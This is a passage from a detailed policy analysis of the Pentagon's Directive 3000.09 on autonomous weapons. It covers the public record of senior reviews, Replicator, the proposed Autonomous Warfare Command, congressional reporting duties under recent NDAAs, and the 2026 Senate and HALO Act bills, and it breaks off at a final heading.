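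The new Autonomous Warfare Command gives the Pentagon another reason to revise the directive. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and its planners intend to discuss acquisition powers with Congress. Paragraph 2.9.e requires the military services, Special Operations Command and the Pentagon's agencies and field activities to submit weapons for senior review. If the new command bought its own drones, they would still need approval under paragraph 1.2.c, but the text would not assign anyone in the command to request it. Outsiders can point out this gap almost a year before the command is due to start work.

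### A reference for laws and diplomacy

Congress now cites Directive 3000.09 by number in law. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires notice to congressional committees of changes to the directive, and Congress has since required notice of waivers granted under it. Citing the directive saves lawmakers from writing and debating their own definition of an autonomous weapon. The Senate's 2026 defense bill, which had not become law when NOTUS described it in June, would write some of the directive's testing requirements into statute.

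A law that cites a Pentagon document by number depends on the Pentagon keeping that document in a recognizable form. A successor to Directive 3000.09 might move senior review and its waiver clause into a separate instruction with a different number. Officials could then argue that a reporting law no longer applied to waivers, unless the law also covered successor documents. Congress would probably object, but it would be better to include successor documents in the law's wording.

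American diplomats have relied on the directive too. Scharre calls the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" a centerpiece of the US position at the United Nations, and says changing it in 2023 would have been very significant. The United States has used the phrase to argue that it already has a serious policy and that the world does not need a treaty. Other governments have been hard to persuade. Human Rights Watch notes that a 2021 American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support.

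The United States had more success with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department introduced it at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued the directive, and released a revised version with other countries that November. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration is not legally binding and covers all military AI, not just weapons.

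Much of its content resembles the Pentagon's rules. Under it, states should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train the people who use or approve the systems. Other provisions closely follow the AI principles reprinted in the directive, including those on well-defined uses, reducing unintended bias, and being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Because the Pentagon had published its rules, governments deciding whether to endorse these commitments could first see how one military had turned similar ones into procedures.

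A state can endorse the declaration and still disagree with the American position on a treaty. Austria, for example, endorsed it and has also campaigned for binding rules. The declaration does not provide for inspections. Endorsing states agree to release appropriate information about how they are carrying it out, but each state decides for itself what is appropriate.

Critics can also use the published text as a reference point. Human Rights Watch compared the 2023 directive with the rules that more than 70 countries wanted in a treaty, and found that it contained neither of the prohibitions the group sought. The directive's definitions also came up in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, according to Just Security. American diplomats have defended the human-judgment standard to other governments for years and would have to explain its removal from a future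 version, but only if the Pentagon published that version.

### Where this scrutiny stops

All of this work examines the directive's text, not how the Pentagon applies it. A reader with both texts can see that the rule on lost communications is gone, but not whether any American drone now picks its own targets when an enemy jams it. Most of Gallego's questions were about safeguards and planning. Only in his question about briefings to allies did he come close to asking where the Pentagon had fielded autonomous weapons, and he did not ask which ones had passed senior review.

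At a briefing on 30 January 2023, campaigners asked directly whether any weapon had gone through review under the 2012 directive. According to Human Rights Watch, the official replied that the department constantly discussed how weapons fell under the directive but that he could not comment on "individual weapons systems". He could have answered yes or no, as a spokesperson nearly did in 2019, without naming a weapon or telling an enemy anything about how one worked.

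People with inside access can learn more than outsiders can from the text. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's AI projects. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), officials said that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The surveyed projects included target-recognition technology. The directive, public since January 2023, requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow the Pentagon's AI principles, but the public learned that practice could fall short of the guidelines only after auditors had questioned the officials involved.

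## What outsiders can find out about particular weapons

In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. That is still the clearest public answer to whether any weapon has gone through it. Since January 2023, officials have declined to repeat or correct that statement. Outsiders can use budgets, contracts and press reports to learn a good deal about what the Pentagon is buying, but they can learn almost nothing about whether a particular drone needed review or got it.

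### Official statements, 2019 to 2026

The 2019 answer came during a public row about ATLAS, an Army program to aim vehicle guns with artificial intelligence. According to Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019), the Army announced the program so clumsily that it surprised the Pentagon's own AI center and inspired headlines about "AI-powered killing machines". That same month, a spokesperson told the outlet that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The statement covered the little over six years since the first directive in November 2012.

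Also in 2019, the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, as Human Rights Watch later noted. This finding was only about what was known, not what the rules had required, which the spokesperson was describing, so it would still have been true if a secret weapon had passed. The researchers may also have relied on what officials told them, in which case the two statements don't confirm each other.

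By September 2022 the Congressional Research Service was more definite, writing that no weapon had gone through senior review because the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons. That reason doesn't quite support the conclusion. According to the same briefing, the review also applied to certain semi-autonomous and human-supervised weapons, so the Pentagon could have sent one of those for review without developing anything fully autonomous. Like Gregory Allen, who made much the same claim that year, the service cited no record from the review process.

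Officials stopped answering questions about particular weapons after the new directive came out. On 30 January 2023, five days after it took effect, an official who was briefing campaign groups would not comment on individual weapons. Breaking Defense then asked the Pentagon the same question it had asked in 2019, and had received no response by the time it published.

*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, from DefenseScoop, describes several more attempts to get answers that year. In the summer, Michael Horowitz, whose office had rewritten the directive, told the outlet that there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems but that he couldn't comment on any particular one. A spokesperson gave much the same answer by email in September. DefenseScoop then asked whether the Pentagon had assessed any autonomous weapons at all, and whether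 silence was official policy. The spokesperson had nothing to add about systems that "have gone through or are currently going through" the process, probably echoing the question rather than confirming that such systems existed.

At a defense technology conference in August 2023, an unnamed senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", but added that it might not be possible to discuss it "because it's not unclassified". The expert also said that officials were putting the new directive's rigor into practice.

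The expert more likely meant that a weapon was in review than that the department was setting up its new procedure. The reason given for not elaborating fits poorly with the procedure, which the Pentagon had already announced, along with the working group, in a public document. The remark is therefore the best public evidence that at least one weapon entered review in 2023, although it comes from one unnamed person at a conference. It is also a rare hint that the details are classified, which is what "not unclassified" literally means.

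The change from an answer to a refusal fits both a Pentagon with weapons under review and one that was only preparing for reviews. Officials may have stopped saying "none" because it was no longer true, since an official who can still truthfully say it has little reason not to. But the department may also have stopped because it expected to begin reviews soon. If it had kept saying "none" until the first review and refused to comment afterwards, anyone could have worked out roughly when that review began.

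### How the briefing for Congress changed

The Congressional Research Service regularly updates its short primer on autonomous weapons. Three editions show that the service has been less willing to make statements about American weapons since officials stopped answering questions.

| Edition | American weapons | Past senior reviews | Question suggested to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | The country "does not currently have" lethal autonomous weapons | None to date | Are the reviews sufficient "if the United States chooses to develop" them? |
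| January 2025 | The country "is not known to currently have" them | Not mentioned | Should it "initiate or accelerate" development? |
| March 2026 | Officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether it is developing or has developed them | Not mentioned | Should it "slow or accelerate" development? |

In 2022 the service made a claim about the weapons themselves. By January 2025 it was describing only what was known about them, and in March 2026 only what officials had confirmed. The 2026 wording also covers weapons in development, while the wording it replaced covered only the inventory.

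None of this shows that the United States acquired an autonomous weapon in those years. The service may just have lost its grounds for a flat denial. The changed question is a small clue that development had begun, because Congress could not otherwise "slow" it. The 2026 edition also drops the condition "if the United States chooses to develop" such weapons from its question about whether the reviews are sufficient. An editor might have made both changes just for balance, so they are not strong evidence.

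Even in 2022, the denial covered less than it seemed to. The primer uses "lethal autonomous weapon" only for systems that nobody supervises, and puts weapons that an operator can halt in another category. Horowitz counts the Phalanx, the Navy's close-in defense gun, as an existing autonomous weapon. The Navy had this gun, which can choose its own targets, throughout the period when the country officially had no lethal autonomous weapons. Horowitz notes that Navy ships have used it in the Red Sea to protect themselves from Houthi missiles, though he doesn't specify in which mode.

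The Phalanx is also one of the few weapons whose review status outsiders know, because a former official explained it and the Navy has never hidden what the gun does.

### What "none reviewed" could mean

If the 2019 answer was accurate, the three main possible explanations are that no autonomous weapon had reached formal development, that some had but all were exempt, and that the Deputy Secretary of Defense had waived the reviews.

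There is fairly good evidence that no program had got far enough for the directive to cover it. The directive doesn't cover research and experiments, and in 2023 Breaking Defense pointed out that even the most advanced autonomous programs were still experimental. Its examples were the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships.

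Fear of the rules may also have kept weapons from reaching the three senior officials for review. Horowitz writes that many people inside the Pentagon believed the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons. An officer who believed that would not have proposed one.

Other designs did not reach the threshold. In 2019, Army sources told Breaking Defense that ATLAS would detect possible targets, judge whether they were hostile and aim a 50 mm cannon, but would have no physical connection to the trigger, so a person would have to fire. In the same article, Bruce Jette, an Army official, suggested that an officer might one day study drone images and authorize a platoon of robots to fire on a group of targets. Under the 2023 glossary, this arrangement could still count as semi-autonomous if the officer had selected a discrete group.

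Exemptions must also explain part of the record. The Pentagon had classed the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as semi-autonomous, and ships and bases already had automatic defenses. Some of those defenses also predate the directive. The Navy had used the Phalanx for 32 years when Carter signed the first version, so no initial development or fielding was left to approve.

Breaking Defense raised the possibility of waivers, and the spokesperson's wording allows for it, since a review that the Deputy Secretary has waived is no longer "required". But there is no public evidence of waivers from that period, and a waiver seems the least likely explanation. Between 2012 and 2019, American forces were mostly fighting insurgents who had little ability to jam a drone's radio link, so they probably had no urgent need for weapons that could attack without an operator. The war in Ukraine has made such a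 need much more plausible.

A program office could also have overlooked the question, since the 2012 text did not make anyone ask it. In that case, nobody would have "required" a review, and the spokesperson could still have been sincere.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Why outsiders lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapon reached formal development | The intended operating modes of every weapon that entered development after November 2012 | The Pentagon announces programs and contracts, but rarely the modes it intends to use |
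| All were exempt | A record for each weapon giving the exemption and the reasons | The directive did not call for these records until 2023 |
| The Deputy Secretary waived the reviews | Signed waivers, or a statement that there were none | In 2019, Congress did not yet require notice of waivers |
| An office overlooked a weapon | An audit comparing each weapon's modes with the exemptions | An outsider would need the same unpublished documents |

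Waivers would be the easiest explanation to check. If the Pentagon stated that it had granted no waivers up to March 2019, that would rule them out without identifying a weapon. It would be harder to find out whether the Pentagon had developed no autonomous weapons or only exempt ones, because there would be no reviews or waivers in either case. For the years before 2023, even an investigator with full access might have to work out the reasons for an exemption from old design documents.

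Experimental programs and exempt weapons together probably explain the 2019 answer. That explanation is much less reliable for the years since, given the August 2023 remark and the number of drones the Pentagon has set out to buy.

### Replicator

On 28 August 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to counter China's larger forces by fielding "multiple thousands" of uncrewed aircraft, ships and ground vehicles within about two years. The Pentagon wanted the machines to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in battle.

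Outsiders disagreed about whether Replicator systems were autonomous weapons. *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) described Hicks as calling for vast numbers of AI-controlled autonomous weapons. However, according to DefenseScoop, Hicks said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which leaves open the possibility that some were.

Outsiders can't tell much from the word "autonomous", because a drone can fly a route by itself without choosing anything to attack. The same announcement could cover a camera drone, a drone that strikes vehicles an operator has picked out, and a drone that finds its own targets, all using the same airframe. Probably only the last would need senior review.

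Fourteen civil society groups asked the Pentagon in a letter whether Replicator would involve autonomous lethal force. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that signed the letter, reported that the Pentagon declined to reply. It found that most public information about the program came from the defense press, the contractors and a few speeches by Hicks. A November 2023 Newsday report described Replicator's funding as uncertain and its details as vague.

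Public budget figures do not show which weapons need review. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for 2026 for autonomous weapons "with varying degrees of human involvement". That description could cover anything from a drone whose operator approves each strike to one that finds and attacks targets on its own, and only some of those weapons would need review. The center's wider estimate, at least $75 billion for AI-driven programs since 2016, leaves out secret programs and those where the use of AI is unclear.

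A contract can identify a weapon's manufacturer, price and quantity, but the company's description of the product may be unreliable. Just Security warns that contractors will often use whatever terms win procurement contracts. Even an accurate brochure for a drone such as Anduril's Altius can't show how the military intends to use it.

Tests are better evidence of what a machine can do. A film of a drone finding and hitting a tank on a range, with no operator involved, would show that it could select a target. But the directive allows such experiments before anyone asks for approval, so the film would not show whether senior officials had reviewed the drone. Film from a real operation could at most show that the drone needed an approval or a waiver, not whether it had one.

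If Replicator included a drone that chose its own targets and was not exempt from senior review, officials had to approve it or waive the review before units could use it in operations. On Hicks' timetable, that meant by about August 2025. There is no public record of either decision. As Deputy Secretary, Hicks had approved the directive, launched Replicator and held the power to waive senior review for any weapon in it. There is no evidence that she used that power, but an outsider could not have ruled it out.

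Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, the same month the expert said the review process had started. Nothing else on the public record links the two.

Newsday reported in November 2023 that there was little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Three years later, the country may already have them without the public being able to tell.

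### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth proposed a new command that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. The team's leaders are Owen West, who took leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who previously led work on uncrewed systems.

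Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, gives detailed administrative instructions. It requires guidance on career fields for robotics by 4 December and discussions with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command's mission is to lead the department "in autonomous warfare" by working with industry to build cheap "unmanned capabilities" at scale.

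Those two phrases don't mean the same thing, because an operator may steer an unmanned drone all the way to its target. Vincent's account of the memo identifies no weapons and does not mention human judgment or senior review, which is unsurprising because the memo is a one-page timetable. Outsiders now know the deadline for choosing the commander, but not whether any weapon the command might use needed a review, passed one or went without one.

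How the command gets its powers will affect how much more outsiders learn. A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, and the legislation would normally be public. But West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could do that in a memorandum, which the Pentagon would not have to publish. The command might then have a role in buying autonomous weapons before the public could find out who was responsible for submitting them for review.

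### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved but did not publish a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how American forces identify and deal with targets. Bloomberg revealed the change in June after seeing internal documents. Amoussou (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, writing that a human operator starts each action under the existing procedures, while the new text describes future systems in which AI could start some steps itself under a person's supervision. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from military operations.

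*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a software company's blog post, quotes more of the doctrine, which refers to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The quoted words don't establish Wondrasek's conclusion that the doctrine ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. An "action" might be sending a drone to take a second look at a suspicious truck, and Amoussou reports that the doctrine keeps human control over decisions to engage.

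Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not set a level, so the doctrine's guidance on which steps software may start, and how closely a person must watch, helps determine what the standard means in practice. The directive's wording did not change in April 2026, so someone who read only the directive would have missed a change in how the military planned to work under it. A reader who also looked up the doctrine might have found an outdated version, because the 2018 edition is the only public one, according to Wondrasek.

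Amoussou calls the new doctrine an internal document but does not say it is classified. If the Pentagon released it, outsiders could compare it with the 2018 edition, as they did with the two versions of the directive.

The directive does not cover much of the software that the doctrine concerns, and some lawmakers want to change this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

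A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets. This is closer to a direct public answer than anything DefenseScoop got in 2023, but it is narrow. It covers tools already in use, not weapons in development. Because it concerns AI, it may not cover a weapon that picks its targets with conventional software, as Israel's Harpy does. The denial would also be consistent with a tool that selected targets and left the strike to a person.

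Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman gave a similar assurance to Schogol, a reporter for Task & Purpose, in an article published the day before Bloomberg's. He said that the American military was not using AI to replace humans, but that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were aiming to. As an example of what they were developing, he described a weapon with an AI-enabled sensor that detects movement and fires automatically. The Phalanx is fairly similar, since it detects incoming missiles and can fire at them automatically, although it defends ships against a much narrower set of targets.

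## What Congress must be told

Apart from annual reviews and briefings, Congress has three standing requirements for information about Directive 3000.09. In three successive defense authorization acts (NDAAs), the yearly laws that set military policy, it required the Pentagon to tell the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber about changes to the directive, the results of senior reviews, and waivers. The legal commentary *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes Congress as building on its own requirements as the issue became more prominent.

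| | Section 251, fiscal 2024 act | Section 1066, fiscal 2025 act | Section 1061, fiscal 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change to the directive | The calendar | A waiver under the directive |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | 31 December each year, from 2025 to 2029 | 30 days after the waiver |
| Contents | What changed and why | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons approved, waived, under review and not approved | The reasons, the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last |
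| Form | A notice | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |

### Changes to the directive

According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 251 requires a description of each change and the reasons for it. The research service calls this a notification, while Basumallik and colleagues call it a briefing. The difference matters somewhat in practice because a written notice stays on file, while a briefing may leave only staff notes.

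In January 2023, the Pentagon dropped the rule on armed drones that lose communications and did not publicly explain why. Congress passed section 251 at the end of that year, too late to require an explanation. Its notice requirement should apply to the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026, but the notice may arrive up to a month after the Pentagon makes the change.

Section 251 requires notice to Congress only of changes to Directive 3000.09 itself. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine may change how units apply the human-judgment standard, and the January 2026 strategy memorandum created a board that can waive some internal requirements. Neither amended the directive, so section 251 did not require notice of either.

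### The yearly lists

Congress asked for more in U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*. Each year the Secretary of Defense must give the committees four lists of lethal autonomous weapon systems:

1. those that senior officials have approved for use under the directive, with the dates
2. those that have received a waiver of senior review, with the dates
3. those under review
4. those that officials did not approve during review

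These lists would answer most of the questions that reporters and campaigners had asked the Pentagon since 2019. The fourth list is perhaps the most useful for judging whether the reviews are strict. A committee that saw 20 approvals and no refusals over several years would have reason to ask what would lead reviewers to refuse a system.

### Notice of waivers

The third duty has no end date. Congress created it in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, which added section 130g to title 10 of the US Code, the part that governs the armed forces.

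The Secretary must now give the committees the reasons for each waiver and its "anticipated duration", neither of which the directive requires. This may discourage some weak requests, since officials have to justify them in writing that a hostile senator could read. But the duration could be "until the end of hostilities", and nothing in the section requires the Pentagon to end the waiver on time.

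Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to tell the committees when it extends a waiver past the expected date. They recommend requiring notice of extensions and regular updates on waivers with no end date. The yearly lists may not help, because each report after the first covers only the period since the previous one, so a waiver granted in 2026 and still in force in 2028 might appear just once.

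Section 1061 also amended the yearly lists to include legal reviews. The second list now covers weapons with a waiver of "any legal review", and the third and fourth cover weapons that are undergoing or have failed one. The Pentagon's 2012 waiver clause did not allow legal review to be waived, but the 2023 version dropped that exception. Whether or not lawmakers had that change in mind, an official who claimed that the clause now allowed waiving legal review would have to report doing so.

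### Which weapons the committees may never hear about

The table covers the different ways the Pentagon might handle the search drone from the earlier sections, which hunts for any vehicle of one type. It assumes that the drone counts as lethal.

| What the Pentagon does with the drone | Notice within 30 days | Yearly lists |
|---|---|---|
| Approves it for development, with the fielding review still to come | No | Unclear |
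| Approves it for use | No | Yes, with the date |
| Refuses approval | No | Yes, without a date |
| Waives senior review | Yes | Yes, with the date |
| Classes it as semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Decides that an earlier approval covers it | No | No new entry |

The fifth row shows the largest gap. If the Army classifies the drone as semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt from senior review, no one has to tell the committees. Congress did not ask for the Pentagon's internal exemption records, or even a count of them. A committee that received four short lists therefore could not tell whether the military had few autonomous weapons or had classified most of the borderline ones as exempt.

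The 2025 amendment may narrow this gap slightly. Under the directive, lawyers must review every autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. If a ship's automatic gun counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, it could therefore belong on the third list during legal review, and on the fourth if the lawyers rejected it. If they cleared it, it would not go on the first list, which covers only approvals by senior officials, so the committees might learn that the gun was under review but not that it was cleared.

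The first row is a different kind of gap. A weapon that has passed the development review isn't yet "approved for use", and its fielding review may be years away. One could count it as still undergoing review until it has passed both reviews. But the Pentagon could also say that no official is currently reviewing it, in which case a drone in full development would not be on any of the lists.

Section 1066 calls for a report on "approval and deployment", but it doesn't require any of the four lists to include units, countries, numbers or dates of use for the weapons the military has deployed.

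### The word "lethal"

Section 1066 covers "lethal autonomous weapon systems", a term that neither it nor the directive defines. Some weapons clearly fall outside the term, such as a hypothetical machine that selects people in a crowd and drives them back with a painful but non-lethal beam. That machine would need senior review, because the exemption for non-lethal weapons covers only those used against equipment, but it would not have to appear on the lists.

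The term's meaning is less clear for weapons that an operator supervises. The Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, reads it as covering only unsupervised weapons. The Secretary could cite that reading to leave an attack drone with a stop button off the lists, even if the drone had gone through both reviews. The better reading is that the lists include supervised weapons, because Congress tied the lists to review under the directive, which counts supervised weapons as autonomous.

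In section 1061, U.S. Congress avoided the problem by requiring notice of "any waiver" under the directive, whether or not the weapon is lethal.

### Successor documents and other waivers

Congress partly prepared for the directive's replacement. Section 1066 covers the directive or "any successor document", while the waiver notice covers the directive or "any successor directive". If the Department moved the waiver clause into an instruction, a lawyer could argue that the 30-day notice no longer applied, because an instruction is not a directive. The argument would be fairly weak, since the heading of section 130g refers to "guidance" on autonomy in weapon systems, but Congress could rule it out by changing "successor directive" to "successor document".

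The 30-day reporting duty might not cover waivers from the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. If the board can waive senior review, its power to do so comes from the Secretary's January 2026 memorandum, so its waivers might not be granted "under" Directive 3000.09. The yearly list is worded more broadly. It covers weapons that have received a waiver of the review requirement, arguably no matter who granted it. The committees might then learn of a board waiver at the end of the year instead of within a month.

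### Thirty days or 48 hours

The Pentagon notifies Congress of a waiver only after granting it, so the committees have no chance to object first. Advance review would be hard to reconcile with "urgent military need", but Congress could have required faster notice. The neighboring section of the US Code, 10 U.S.C. 130f, requires the Pentagon to notify the same committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that includes certain lethal strikes and capture raids.

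Suppose the Deputy Secretary waived review of the search drone on 1 March and a unit used it in an attack on 5 March. If the attack counted as a sensitive operation, the committees would hear about it by 7 March, but notice of the waiver might not arrive until 31 March. Members could therefore know about the attack for more than three weeks before learning that the weapon had skipped senior review.

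The Deputy Secretary must already have had a reason to grant the waiver, and writing it down does not take 30 days. A deadline of 48 hours, or a rule that notice must arrive before first use where possible, would add little work for the Pentagon. The longer period would still be adequate for many waived weapons, because they would take weeks or months to reach a unit and the committees would have the notice before anyone used them.

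### The first yearly report

The first set of lists was due on 31 December 2025, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered it. The Congressional Research Service explained the reporting duty in March 2026 without mentioning a report, as did Basumallik and colleagues in July. Neither was trying to track compliance, so these omissions are weak evidence that the report was late.

It is slightly better evidence that no list of approved weapons was public. The research service wrote in the same briefing that officials had not confirmed developing such weapons, and it would hardly have written that if the Pentagon had published a report naming one.

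Several things could explain the lack of a public list. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, sent four empty lists, or put the names of all the weapons in a classified annex. It may also have sent an unclassified report that neither it nor the committees chose to release. The explanation matters for oversight because the committees would know which weapons had passed if they had received a classified annex, but might know no more than the public if the Pentagon had missed the deadline.

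Neither section 1066 nor section 1061 requires anyone to publish anything, so even an unclassified report may not become public. The Pentagon can restrict unclassified documents, and the committees can choose not to release them. In December 2024, DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* called the requirement notable "for public transparency", and it does remove one obstacle, because nobody has to declassify the main report before releasing it. A journalist could request the unclassified part under the Freedom of Information Act, though the Pentagon could claim one of the act's exemptions.

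The Secretary also decides which periods are "relevant" for the first report. A report that went back to November 2012 would show whether the Deputy Secretary had granted any waivers before the Pentagon's 2019 statement that no weapon had needed senior review. A report that began in January 2023, with the current directive, would not answer that question. Later reports would not cover the earlier years either, since each begins where the last one ended. If the first report is late, the Secretary must still give the committees the full history, because the special rule applies to the first report the Pentagon actually submits.

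Neither statute sets a penalty for a missing report or notice, so the committees would have to press for it themselves. One way is to restrict funds. For example, a provision in the Senate's 2027 defense bill would restrict the Air Force Secretary's travel money until Congress gets a briefing on an unrelated laboratory project. Congress has not set a similar condition for the weapon lists. The next lists are due on 31 December 2026.

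### The Senate committee's 2027 provisions

In 2026 lawmakers began trying to put the rules themselves into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 10 June, by a vote of 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted text on autonomous weapons that largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The text also takes a good deal from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

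Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026) would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI with appropriate human oversight. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment." Because that standard would be in law, the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting a directive.

The bill then defines two levels of human judgment. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. These are levels of danger, and the bill doesn't specify what a person must do at either one. They differ mainly in testing, which must follow the full list of requirements at Level 2 but only the relevant ones at Level 1. The bill separately calls for supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it chose targets, but only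 "to the maximum extent practicable". The phrase "when appropriate given system design" further softens some of these duties. A manufacturer could argue that a drone built to work without a radio link was not designed for supervision.

The Arms Control Association describes the bill as codifying the existing review process. The bill would codify most of the checks, but it would change who must make them. The directive requires three approvals at each stage. The bill requires verification only by the under secretary for research and engineering, or another person the Secretary designates, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon could keep the other approvals, but the law would not require them. The same under secretary is in charge of the Barrier Removal Board.

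In other ways the bill is stricter than the directive:

- The first review would come before prototyping, not just before formal development.
- Each verification would expire after three years.
- Weapons that the Pentagon had exempted under the directive would need review, unless one of the bill's own exceptions applied.
- AI that helps to validate targets or decide on attacks in lethal operations would need verification too, even though much of this software now falls outside the directive.
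- The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of incidents, including cases where a weapon selected the wrong target but did not fire.

Weapons exempt under section 1647 would escape both the review and the design standards, which still apply to weapons exempt under the directive. Section 1647's definition of an autonomous weapon also leaves out a system that merely uses "autonomous terminal guidance" to find "a target class designated by a human operator". Under the directive, choosing a class of targets does not count as selecting a target. The maker of the search drone could claim that its operator designates a class, "vehicles of this type", and that the drone only guides itself to one. Terminal guidance normally means the last part of a flight, so a 40-minute search ought not to qualify, but under the present directive the maker could not make this argument.

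Basumallik and colleagues note that the bill doesn't mention the directive's waiver process, which leaves the future of that process unclear. The bill's closing rule of construction could work in a similar way to a waiver. Under that rule, nothing in the section prevents the rapid deployment of military capabilities that rely on AI "in a national security crisis", a conflict or a war. The rule names no official to make that decision and sets no time limit. If the Pentagon used the rule to field a weapon without verification, it might argue that it had granted no waiver and so owed the committees no notice under section 130g.

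The bill would give the committees a yearly report until 2037, but only on the "administration" of the section. The report would not have to name weapons or be unclassified. The Pentagon's operational test office would oversee the testing, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### The HALO Act

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a stricter bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), on 8 June 2026. It would require the Pentagon to name a commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks by the weapons it covers. That commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The bill uses the word "control", which the Pentagon removed from several parts of the directive in 2023.

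It would also write the directive's requirement for senior officials' approval into law and change the test for exempting semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon would be exempt only if it had no capability to operate autonomously, regardless of how the Pentagon intended to use it. A drone that could find and attack targets on its own would need review even if doctrine forbade that use, and an engineer could check a captured drone for the capability. The drawback is that the senior officials might have to review many more weapons, including some whose autonomous functions nobody planned to use.

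The bill would restore and widen the deleted rule on lost communications. If an uncrewed weapon lost its link, it could not select and attack targets, or groups, classes or types of target, that an operator had not already selected. It is unclear whether the search drone could still attack under this rule, because its operator has selected a type of vehicle but not the individual vehicle that the drone attacks.

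| | Directive (2023) | Senate committee bill | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Three officials at each stage | One official, after consulting the vice chairman | Three officials at each stage |
| Skipping review in an emergency | Waiver by the Deputy Secretary | No waiver clause, but a broad exception for crises and war | No waiver clause |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt if the Pentagon intends no autonomous use | Mostly outside the bill's definition | Exempt if they cannot operate autonomously |
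| Automatic local defense of crewed bases and craft | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, except in crowded areas or near essential civilian infrastructure |
| What the committees would get | Nothing under the directive itself | A yearly report with no required list | The compliance status of each covered weapon in use |

The requirement in the last row would be the biggest change for Congress. Within a year of the act's passage, the Pentagon would have to review every covered weapon in use and state in writing whether each one complied. This would include most weapons exempt from senior review, so the committees would get something close to an inventory. Twice a year after that, they would get a list of fielded weapons that the Pentagon could not certify. The reports would also go to the intelligence and judiciary committees.

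The HALO Act has two drafting problems that a committee could fix. It orders the Pentagon to "immediately cease all use" of a weapon that fails the review, but then calls for any justification for "continued use" in the meantime. A clause on urgent defense seems meant to exempt systems that shoot down incoming missiles and drones, but as written it exempts "unmanned aircraft systems" themselves, if deaths or serious injuries are not foreseeable.

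The bill's only direct rule on publication would require the Pentagon to publish its AI principles and its strategy for applying them, and to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect. Neither this bill nor the Senate committee's would require the Pentagon to tell the public which weapons have passed review.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

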